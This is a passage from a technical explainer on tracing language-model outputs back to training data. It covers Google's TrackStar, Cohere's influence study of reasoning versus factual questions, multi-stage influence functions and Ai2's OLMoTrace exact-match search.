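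V comes from the optimizer, Adafactor, which keeps a running estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient during training. Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the comparison, so TrackStar divides each gradient entry by its typical size. The division has to come before the projection, which mixes many parameters into each number. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left*, a blog post, illustrates the effect with a toy classifier of handwritten digits. With large but irrelevant features added to the images, a training image of the same digit outscored one of a different digit 72.8% of the time without the division and 95.4% with it. On clean images, the division made the results slightly worse.

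The projection P reduces a gradient from 8 billion entries to 65,536. A single random matrix that did this would need about 524 trillion entries. TrackStar instead treats the gradient of a group of layers as a matrix W and multiplies it by one small random matrix on each side, P₀WP₁ᵀ, which produces a 64 × 64 block. The 8-billion-parameter model has eight groups of four layers, with separate blocks for attention and MLP weights, making 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers each. These cover all the parameters except the token embeddings, while Anthropic's study covered only the MLP weights.

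R is an autocorrelation matrix like TRAK's, but with an addition. When Chang and colleagues estimated it from training passages alone, the top results often imitated the template of the question, whatever the fact. The queries all use phrases such as "is located in the following country:", so their gradients have a lot in common. The researchers therefore computed a second matrix from the queries themselves and mixed the two:

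R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_training.

Multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which R is large. The mixture therefore suppresses what the queries have in common and gives more weight to what distinguishes one fact from another. For the full corpus, Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 so that the queries' matrix would suppress about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The open-source library Bergson uses the same number by default. Someone with a single query and no related ones has to rely on the training matrix. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which directions to suppress is somewhat subjective, so a TrackStar ranking partly reflects the investigator's view of what is irrelevant.

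Finally, taking the cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors. Without this step, long or unusual passages, which tend to have large gradients, turn up among the top results for many unrelated queries. Ignoring length also means that the score, which lies between −1 and 1, no longer estimates a change in loss as an ordinary influence score does. It is useful only for ranking passages.

### The search and its two yardsticks

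The corpus was the English part of C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Chang and colleagues trained three models on it from scratch, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, going through the corpus twice for each. They therefore had everything the formula requires, including the optimizer's V, which developers rarely release.

The queries came from T-REx, a dataset that links facts to the Wikipedia sentences that state them. The researchers wrote a template for each of 97 kinds of relation, producing prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", to which the answer is "USA". The largest model completed 32.4% of these prompts correctly. The researchers sampled 5,415 facts, ranging from rare to very common, from a set of 1.2 million. In the main tests, the query contained the correct answer, even for the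 1,592 questions that the largest model got wrong. The software scored every passage for every query, so a passage could rank at the top even if it shared no words with the question.

C4 has no labels showing which passages state which facts, so Chang and colleagues had a separate language model judge this. In a manual check of 200 verdicts, 13% of those marked as supporting and 11% of the others were wrong. The researchers used the model's verdicts to calculate the MRR and the recall at 10, the share of queries with at least one supporting passage among the top ten.

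Neither measure uses the model that answered the question. To find out whether the retrieved passages influence that model, Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch test as a substitute for retraining. The test trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining. The passage's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, and the researchers averaged the scores of the top ten passages for each query.

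| Method | MRR | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a Google model that compares texts by meaning | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product (TrackStar without R or normalization) | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine (TrackStar without R) | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that support a fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. The researchers saw the same pattern when they searched only the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in T-REx. The sentences that T-REx lists as stating the fact raised the probability by an average of 0.52 percentage points, while TrackStar's raised it by 0.90. Rewording the prompts in two other ways didn't change the ranking.

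### How far to trust the tail-patch test

The test measures how a passage affects the model when it sees the passage once more at the end of training, which may differ from the effect the first time. Matlin and colleagues similarly warn that the examples that mattered most in a model's past training are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

The test also gives TrackStar an advantage over BM25. One training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, so for a small step the change in the query's loss is roughly a dot product of the passage's and query's gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. This resemblance didn't guarantee a good result, because the plain dot product matches the test most closely and scored almost nothing. Chang and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that their corrections helped here, because the corrections lower the ranking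 of passages with a large effect on everything. They conclude that the corrections remove noise.

An experiment at ETH Zurich gave the opposite result. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences the model had written. One training step on BM25's top passage changed a sentence's probability by an average of 159% of its original value, compared with 3.9% for TrackStar's top passage and 1.6% for a random one. Unlike Google's researchers, the Zurich group counted falls in probability as well as rises, left out the matrix computed from the queries, and used whole sentences instead of short answers. A whole sentence can share far more words with its sources than a place name can, and Berdoz and colleagues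 attribute BM25's success to overlapping words.

They also checked the tail-patch test against retraining, using a second model that they had trained on literary texts. Their own method, which had the highest tail-patch scores for larger groups of passages, also picked the passages whose removal raised the loss most. This is encouraging, but the check covered only four sentences. I therefore think TrackStar's lead over BM25 is well supported for short factual answers from Google's model but unproven for longer text.

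### Why TRAK failed on the larger search

TRAK reached an MRR of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues repeated its original type of test, in which each supporting text competes with only 300 distractors. Its MRR fell to 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences, and the passages it retrieved slightly lowered the probability of the answer.

Part of the problem is the number of competing sentences. If an irrelevant sentence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of outscoring the right one, then on average only 0.3 of 300 distractors will do so, and the right sentence will usually come first. In a set of 19.6 million sentences, an average of 19,600 will outscore it.

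But BM25 still reached 0.592 in the same search, so size alone can't explain the collapse. Chang and colleagues attribute it largely to the factor (1 − p), along with the lack of normalization. TRAK uses the gradient of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1 / (1 − p) times as large as the gradient of the loss, −log p, and then multiplies the score by (1 − p) to undo the difference. For a classifier, which makes one prediction per example, the two factors cancel exactly. A passage has hundreds of predictions, each with its own p, and TRAK applies one average correction to all of them. The gradient is then multiplied by 100 for a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99, but only by 2 for one with probability 0.5. The most predictable tokens, which carry the least information about any particular fact, can outweigh the rest.

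A method that looks sound on a small set of candidates can be useless on a real corpus. TRAK's MRR in this search was 0.001, and correcting each token separately raised it to 0.122. Projected loss gradients scored 0.064 without any correction and 0.266 when normalized, and the complete TrackStar formula reached 0.365.

### What the influential passages contained

When a fact's two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the fact. Another 40% or so contained at least part of one entity's name. Chang and colleagues publish examples that suggest several ways a passage can help a model towards an answer without stating it.

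| Query | Highest-ranked passage | Likely connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of: Addis Ababa | A biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist who writes about Ethiopia | The first name suggests the country |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema had the following native language: Dutch | A family-history entry that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam | One step of reasoning from birthplace to language |
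| Disneyland is named after: Walt Disney | A page about Gerlaw City and Robert Gerlaw, the man it is named after | The same relation between other names |
| Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country: Germany | Details of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra | Another orchestra with a city in its name |
| Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit | An advertisement for a podcast about games and comics | None visible |

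A passage can also be influential because it makes a common answer more likely. For example, "English" is a good guess when a question asks for a language, so any passage that raises the word's probability helps a little with every such question. Across all the queries, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Matches on part of a name were more frequent for rare facts, which is consistent with a model that hasn't learned about the person and predicts an answer from the name.

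Some very common facts also had fewer supporting passages near the top of TrackStar's rankings. Chang and colleagues think the model may learn facts such as which country Munich is in early in training, so TrackStar, which uses only the final checkpoint, can miss the passages that state them. Other cases come from faulty questions in T-REx, such as one about which country "City" is in.

The irrelevant results were often long or repetitive. TrackStar adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, so many weak similarities can outweigh one sentence that states the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in models fine-tuned on invented facts, and reduces it by counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

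### Tracing wrong answers

For the 1,592 questions that the largest model got wrong, Chang and colleagues also searched for passages that influenced the wrong answer. In 28.5% of these cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer. Many of the answers were reasonable. The model gave Ricky Gervais's job as "actor" where T-REx has "comedian", and the top passage calls him an actor, director and writer. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and the top passage describes the Victoria Park in London.

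Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing. When asked for the language of "Présent", it answered "English" instead of "French". One of the top passages was a website notice with repeated statements that an entry is only available in English and other languages. A developer could use results like these to separate errors in an answer key from errors in the model, and to find junk text to remove. But no one retrained the model without that notice, so its role in the wrong answer is unconfirmed.

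### Larger models rely more on supporting text

In the search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training. Chang and colleagues infer that better models learn facts more from passages that state them. The rise could also mean that TrackStar works better on better models, since its ranking is the only evidence for what the models rely on. The gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters. It is also wide in small models, where Sindlinger and colleagues found that TrackStar was the best of three influence methods on facts, but at most 35% of its top ten results were the sentences they were looking for.

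### What the index costs to store

Each compressed gradient has 65,536 numbers of 4 bytes each, or 256 KiB. For the whole of C4 that comes to

365,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 95.7 trillion bytes ≈ 87 TiB.

One TiB is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 1.1 trillion. Uncompressed gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken up 32 GB per passage, or nearly 12 million TB altogether. Storage constraints set the limit of 65,536. Accuracy had begun to level off at that size for the two smaller models but was still improving for the largest.

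C4 is small by current standards. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One compressed gradient per document would need

3,200,000,000 × 65,536 × 4 bytes ≈ 839 trillion bytes ≈ 763 TiB.

Even that is optimistic, because these documents average about 1,460 tokens, compared with about 440 for a C4 passage, and longer documents make the dilution worse. Splitting them into pieces of C4's average length would give about 10.5 billion pieces and an index of roughly 2,500 TiB.

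Later methods store the gradients more compactly. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, approximate each block as the product of one column and one row of numbers. A 64 × 64 block then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096, which would cut TrackStar's C4 index to about 2.7 TiB and the one for 3.2 billion documents to about 24 TiB. On the fine-tuning data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the approximation reduced an index from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB but lowered the tail-patch score from 0.55% to 0.50%. Using some of the saved space for a larger projection raised the score to 0.99% with an index of 647 GiB. Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keeps only one bit per number. On GPT-2, this took one-sixteenth of the space of the other compression methods tested and predicted the results of retraining more accurately.

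Compression can also reduce accuracy compared with methods that keep the full gradient. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, TrackStar's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the results of retraining on parts of the data, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC. But EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer the queries, while TrackStar took four minutes once its index was built.

None of these savings removes the need to compute a gradient for every passage at least once. Li and colleagues tested their method on up to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a hundredth of the number of passages in C4, and left tests on full pretraining corpora to future work.

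## Cohere's comparison of reasoning questions and factual questions

Google's queries all had short factual answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics questions that a model works out step by step. It studied two Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that Cohere had trained on the same data.

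A model that calculates the slope of a line might be retrieving a memorised answer or applying a method. Ruis and colleagues reasoned that if it were retrieving answers, a few documents containing the answer would have a large influence on its response to each question. If it were applying a general method, many documents would each have a small influence, and the same documents would matter for every question of that type. They concluded that the models mostly use procedural knowledge, meaning methods learned from documents that explain or carry out a similar calculation. The evidence is fairly good for slopes, weaker for arithmetic, and poor for linear equations.

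### The questions

Each model answered 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions. For the 7B model, half of the reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and half asked for the slope of the line through two points. The 35B model answered the same slope questions, plus linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Ruis and colleagues chose problem types that the model solved at least 80% of the time, and no answer required a fraction. Each model answered half of its factual questions correctly.

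The query included all of the model's written reasoning. Because this reasoning is much longer than a one-line factual answer, the researchers divided each score by the model's loss on the whole answer, in nats.

### One pass through 5 million documents

Ranking a whole corpus for even a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining, because both require running every document through the model and then working backwards through the layers to get the document's gradient.

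Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC, the curvature approximation from Anthropic's 2023 study. Unlike Google's researchers, they did not save document gradients for later questions. They could make only one pass through the documents, and even with compressed query gradients, only about 100 questions fit in memory.

Using the whole corpus would also have taken too much computation. The researchers went through the training data in its original order and took six random 512-token documents from each batch. This gave them 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, from every stage of training. A corpus of one trillion tokens would be 400 times as large.

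### Correlations between questions of the same type

Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million scores for every pair of questions. In the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. In the 35B model, it averaged 0.16 for pairs of linear equations and 0.03 for pairs of factual questions, and pairs of slope questions had the strongest correlations.

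The paper reports very small p-values, but with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.002 would be statistically significant, so the size of the correlation is more informative. The correlation of 0.32 means that a document's score on one slope question accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores on another. This connection is real but weaker than the paper's phrase "strongly predictive" suggests.

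Slope questions also look alike, so the researchers tested whether this explains the result by writing control questions that look similar but require no reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. In the 7B model, the average correlation between that control question and the real slope questions was only 0.05. For each group of questions, the researchers then counted the pairs within the group that had a higher correlation than any pairing of a question in the group with one outside it.

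| Group of questions | Pairs above the threshold | Highest correlation in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Facts, 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Facts, 35B | 0 of 780 | Below the threshold |

Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial similarity mostly explains the correlations for linear equations. It also contributes to the other correlations. One pair of slope questions, whose answers were identical except for the numbers, had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair, whose answers used the same method and reached the same result but had different line breaks, had a correlation of 0.55. The control questions can't rule out an effect of layout, because their answers are usually shorter and don't follow the layout of a worked slope. A better control would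 use the same layout for two different procedures.

TrackStar suppresses what the queries' gradients have in common, whereas Cohere's study uses it as evidence. This common part reflects both the procedure and the stock phrases of the written answer, and a correlation cannot separate the two.

### What the top documents contained

The contents of the highest-ranked documents are better evidence that procedures matter. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the 7B model, and all 20 in the 35B model, at least one of the top 100 documents shows how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and returns the equation of the line.

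Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They used a larger Cohere model, Command R+, to find possible matches and checked these by hand. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if separate documents contained all of its steps. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7B model and 30% for the 35B model, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found two answers for the 7B model and none for the 35B model. (Two out of 40 is 5%, although the paper's text gives 7.4%.)

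A worksheet on the order of operations ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12. It happens to contain the step 5 − 3, but it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. By contrast, a list of trivia that gives the height of Mount Everest was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions, including one about the largest ocean, which the list also names.

### Less influence from each document

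Documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and this influence varied less from question to question. The control questions resembled the factual ones in this respect, so mathematical wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason.

In the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning drew on a broader set of documents. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also consider noise as a possible explanation. For the slope question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

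For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. Ruis and colleagues think this is because the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one. Noise in the scores may also explain some of the difference, since documents that explain how to calculate a slope ranked near the top for both models.

### The role of code

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes many about programming, supplied 50 times as many of the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as its share of the training data would predict for the 7B model, and 62 times as many for the 35B model. Between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000, other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected for reasoning questions and half as often for factual ones.

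However, code was about equally over-represented among the documents with the most negative influence, and it was also over-represented for the control questions that need no reasoning. These results show that code strongly affects how the models write this kind of text, but they don't show that it teaches them to reason.

Retraining gives more direct evidence. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes small models trained with one data source left out at a time. StarCoder, a collection of code, helped with mathematics more than OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, helped with code. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of web pages, hurt performance in both areas the most.

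### Can the sample rule out retrieval?

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results also fit the opposite conclusion. If the models rely on rare documents for reasoning, a small sample would probably miss them, and every sampled document would seem to have little influence. They think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents are clearly relevant and partly because the sample contains many answers that the models seem not to use.

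Cohere's researchers searched a random part of the sample of 5 million documents for answers to the steps of the arithmetic questions. For 13 of the 20 questions, they found a document ranked outside the top 500 that answers one of the steps. For one question, they found answers to both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns arithmetic. For slopes and linear equations, the search found answers outside the top 500 for only three steps. The 35B model did only those two tasks, and the researchers found only seven documents that answer any of its steps. Four of the seven ranked in the top 1,000, compared with 15 of 17 for its factual questions. The difference is in the direction Ruis and colleagues predict, but it rests on very few documents. If the sample contains almost no answers, we can infer little from their absence from the top 500.

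A document outside the top 500 can still rank highly. For example, a forum post that contains 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needs that sum, which puts it in the top 0.05%.

Another problem is that so many documents contain 5 + 4 = 9 that each could score close to zero even if the model had memorised the sum. Repetition can't explain the whole contrast, though, because the height of Everest is also in a great many documents, and documents that state it still ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh for that question.

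The study is therefore stronger evidence that documents about procedures influence these answers than that the models don't retrieve the steps. Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence rather than proof, and note that models can still retrieve answers that appear often enough in their training data.

They also did not retrain a model without those documents. Their retraining tests used fine-tuning data. A 7B model's accuracy on a reading comprehension test was 38% when they removed the 2,000 most influential of 8,000 fine-tuning examples, and 57% when they removed 2,000 at random. Repeating this for pretraining data would have been extremely expensive.

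### How far three tasks generalize

All three tasks require applying a short, fixed procedure to whole numbers. Scores mostly did not correlate between tasks, so a document that helps with slopes doesn't necessarily help with arithmetic. This is evidence that models learn particular procedures from documents, not that some documents teach reasoning in general. Code is the researchers' main candidate for data that helps with many tasks, but they leave open whether it does and whether other kinds of reasoning, such as inductive reasoning, work the same way.

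The scores also leave out the attention layers. Ruis and colleagues noticed that the particular numbers in a question hardly affected the correlations, and suggested that attention may handle those numbers. If so, the study may have measured where the wording and sequence of steps come from but missed part of the calculation.

### Two stages of training

Cohere's base models are poor at following instructions, so Ruis and colleagues took the answers and the query gradients from fine-tuned versions. They took the document gradients and the curvature from the base models. Write θ_pt for the pretrained parameters, θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones, and H_pt for the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Apart from constant factors, the score is

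∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

This formula assumes that fine-tuning preserves any change a document makes to the pretrained parameters. It also leaves out the influence of the fine-tuning data, which could have taught the models how to show their steps. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning. The examples that most improved performance in mathematics were mainly mathematical, with some code.

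Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, derive a score that takes fine-tuning into account. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss L_ft:

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖².

The constant α sets the strength of the pull towards the pretrained values. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

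∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

Suppose that removing a document shifts θ_pt by a small amount δ. Differentiating this condition shows that θ_ft shifts by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ δ, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. The ordinary influence function gives δ as (1/N) H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt). Combining the two and dropping the constants gives the multi-stage influence function:

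∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt).

Fine-tuning removes most of the pretraining document's effect in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves sharply, because the fine-tuning data largely determine the parameters there, but leaves the effect almost unchanged in flat directions. Cohere's formula is the special case in which the fine-tuning loss is nearly flat in every direction.

For example, the one-parameter model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10 has a pretrained value of 4. Fine-tuning it on the single number 0, with α = 1, gives 2, halfway between 0 and 4. Without the 10, the pretrained value would be 2 and the fine-tuned value 1. Removing the 10 therefore moves the pretrained model by 2 but the fine-tuned model by only 1, and Cohere's formula would count the full shift of 2.

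Bao and colleagues checked their assumption on two pairs of open models and found that fine-tuning had changed the weights by no more than 8% of their overall size. They then asked BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned model, factual questions and ranked Wikipedia sentences by influence. With light damping, their method ranked the sentences that state the facts higher than BM25 did, and higher than an influence function that uses only the fine-tuned model. With the heaviest damping they tried, its advantage over that influence function was small. A sentence counts as correct in this benchmark if it supports the answer, whether or not the model learned the answer from it.

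The document ranked as most influential for an answer can contradict it. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter model answered that fortune cookies come from China, but the top-ranked document, a Wikipedia article, explains that they are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar cookie in the 19th century.

Bao and colleagues did not test reasoning questions, so it is unclear how much their correction would change Cohere's rankings. They also save computation by scoring only documents whose meaning is close to the question's. That filter could remove documents central to Cohere's claim, which share a procedure with the question but not a subject.

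### Counting phrases in the whole corpus

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, reached a similar conclusion by counting phrases, which allowed them to search entire corpora. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the correct answers. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they estimated

P(b | a) = (number of documents containing both a and b) / (number of occurrences of a).

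Wang and colleagues then compared this estimate with the probability the model gave to b. If the two rise and fall together across many pairs, the model's answers follow the frequencies in its training data, a pattern the researchers call distributional memorization. They treat a weaker correlation as a sign of generalization.

The main tests used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and the Pile, their 207-billion-token pretraining corpus. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. The correlation was not statistically significant on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for either the Pythia or the OLMo models.

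This result agrees with Cohere's and avoids its sampling problem. But the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. A model that is mostly guessing would also show no correlation with the corpus, so the lack of correlation isn't good evidence of generalization. Cohere's researchers avoided this by choosing tasks their models could do. Wang and colleagues also compared gradients, but for only 50 documents per test question and not for GSM8K.

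### Later work on open data

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Cohere's study on an open corpus. The closest work is *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, which compares reasoning with knowledge in the open model Olmo 3. It groups documents by topic and format, because the scores of individual documents are too noisy to show which parts of the corpus support which abilities.

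A controlled experiment supports the idea that models can learn facts and procedures from different documents. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a world of 64 entities and eight relations, where each fact states which entity is reached by following one relation from another entity. They trained a one-layer model on every fact separately, but used only some of the facts in worked examples that chain several together. They tested it on chains that included facts missing from the worked examples. The model was more accurate when trained on a mixture of single facts and worked examples than on either alone.

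In Cohere's paper, Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could focus on data that demonstrates procedures instead of trying to cover every case. Huang and colleagues' results complicate this advice, because they found that when chains of reasoning are longer, a larger share of training should generally go to single facts.

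## OLMoTrace: exact text matches in 4.6 trillion tokens

Google's and Cohere's researchers had to compute a gradient for every document they searched, which limited them to a fairly small corpus or a sample. OLMoTrace matches text instead of computing gradients. Within a few seconds, it takes an answer from one of the OLMo models, finds passages in it that appear word for word anywhere in that model's training data, and lists documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, added the tool to its public chat site in April 2025.

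### A sorted list of suffixes

OLMoTrace runs on infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. Infini-gram's index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to the end, so a corpus containing only "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. A suffix array sorts a corpus's suffixes alphabetically and lists their starting positions in that order.

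| Starting position | Suffix, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. The index stores only these numbers and one copy of the text. Every phrase in the corpus is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the list. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion tokens this takes about 42 steps. The real index sorts tokens by their ID numbers instead of words by their letters, but the search works the same way. The index takes about 7 bytes per token, or 32 TB for this corpus, so it has to stay on disk.

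### Why one lookup per starting position is enough

Suppose the model's answer is "the cat on the mat". For each position in the answer, the software must find the longest stretch starting there that occurs in the corpus. It would take many lookups per position to search for "the", then "the cat", then "the cat on", and so on until a search fails.

Liu and colleagues found a way to find the longest match with one search. The software looks up everything from the starting position to the end of the answer. The phrase "the cat on the mat" isn't in the corpus, but the search still ends where it would belong in the list, between "sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mat". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. Because the list is sorted, if a suffix further along began with the same three words as the answer, every suffix in between would too, including the neighbour.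 The software therefore compares the answer with only the two neighbours. The first shares no opening words with it, and the second shares "the cat".

| Rest of the answer | Longest match in the corpus | Last word of the match |
|---|---|---|
| the cat on the mat | the cat | 2nd |
| cat on the mat | cat | 2nd |
| on the mat | on the mat | 5th |
| the mat | the mat | 5th |
| mat | mat | 5th |

Some of these matches lie inside others. To remove them, the software goes down the list and keeps a match only if it ends later than every match before it. That leaves "the cat" and "on the mat", which are the maximal spans.

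The lookups are independent, so they can run at the same time, and disk read speed limits how fast they finish. Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts. Each lookup takes about 40 steps in every part, with two disk reads per step, or 960 reads for each token of the answer. At 80,000 reads per second, a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds.

### From maximal spans to a list of documents

Finding the maximal spans is the first of five steps. A span also can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end partway through a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives an example about the singer Celine Dion in which one span ends with "when she won the 1988" and another begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". A document that matches either span might not contain the whole claim.

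The second step removes commonplace spans. The software multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data to get the span's unigram probability, which is low for spans that are long or contain rare words. In the six-word toy corpus, "the" appears twice and every other word once, so "the cat" has a probability of 2/6 × 1/6, or about 0.056, and "on the mat" has 1/6 × 2/6 × 1/6, or about 0.009. OLMoTrace keeps the least probable spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. It keeps only "on the mat" from the five-word answer, and would keep 23 spans from a 458-token answer. Text without a highlight may therefore still occur in the training data.

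In the third step, the software retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining span. Most spans occur no more than ten times. For the others, it picks ten occurrences at random, so it may miss a document that influenced the model.

The fourth step merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, point out that the merged span may not occur anywhere in the corpus. If one document contains "the cat sat" and another "cat sat down", OLMoTrace would highlight all of "the cat sat down", although neither document contains it.

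Finally, BM25 ranks the documents by the words they share with the user's prompt and the model's answer combined. The interface labels each document as high, medium or low relevance, and gives each highlight the colour of its most relevant document.

### Scale, speed and relevance

The index covers every stage of training. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the stages are pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and post-training, which turns the model into an assistant.

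| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of the models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on one machine without graphics processors.

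The researchers also measured how relevant the top-ranked documents were. A human expert scored the first five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The average was 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for all five. GPT-4o gave the same documents averages of 1.73 and 1.28, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. The researchers then used GPT-4o to tune the system. For example, ranking spans by unigram probability instead of length raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%.

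GPT-4o gave the final version scores of 1.82 and 1.50. By that measure, 63% of the top-ranked documents were relevant. These figures may be slightly high, because the researchers tuned the system on the same conversations with the same judge, and no human scored the final version.

### Three examples

Liu and colleagues give three examples of how people might use the tool. In the first, a model writes that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can open a matching document and often find the address of the original web page. The match shows that the training data included a page with this statement, but the statement could still be false. The user has to judge the page, which is easier than judging the model's answer alone.

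The second example is a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien. The phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matches a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the model didn't invent the phrase, but it doesn't show that the model learned it from that story. Bilbo says the same line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so many other pages probably quote it.

In the third example, a model correctly solves a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210, and the whole calculation appears word for word in the post-training data. The model could have memorised this step or worked it out, because anyone who writes the standard formula in the standard notation produces the same text. The Cohere study found documents that contained steps of its arithmetic problems but had little estimated influence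 on the answers. The match also doesn't show how the model chose this calculation.

Ai2's launch announcement said that OLMoTrace helps users fact-check answers and provides data needed for auditing and regulation. The paper is more cautious, and warns that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. A match doesn't measure whether a document influenced the output or supports its claims, and Google's results showed that influential and supporting documents can differ.

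### Chance matches and missing matches

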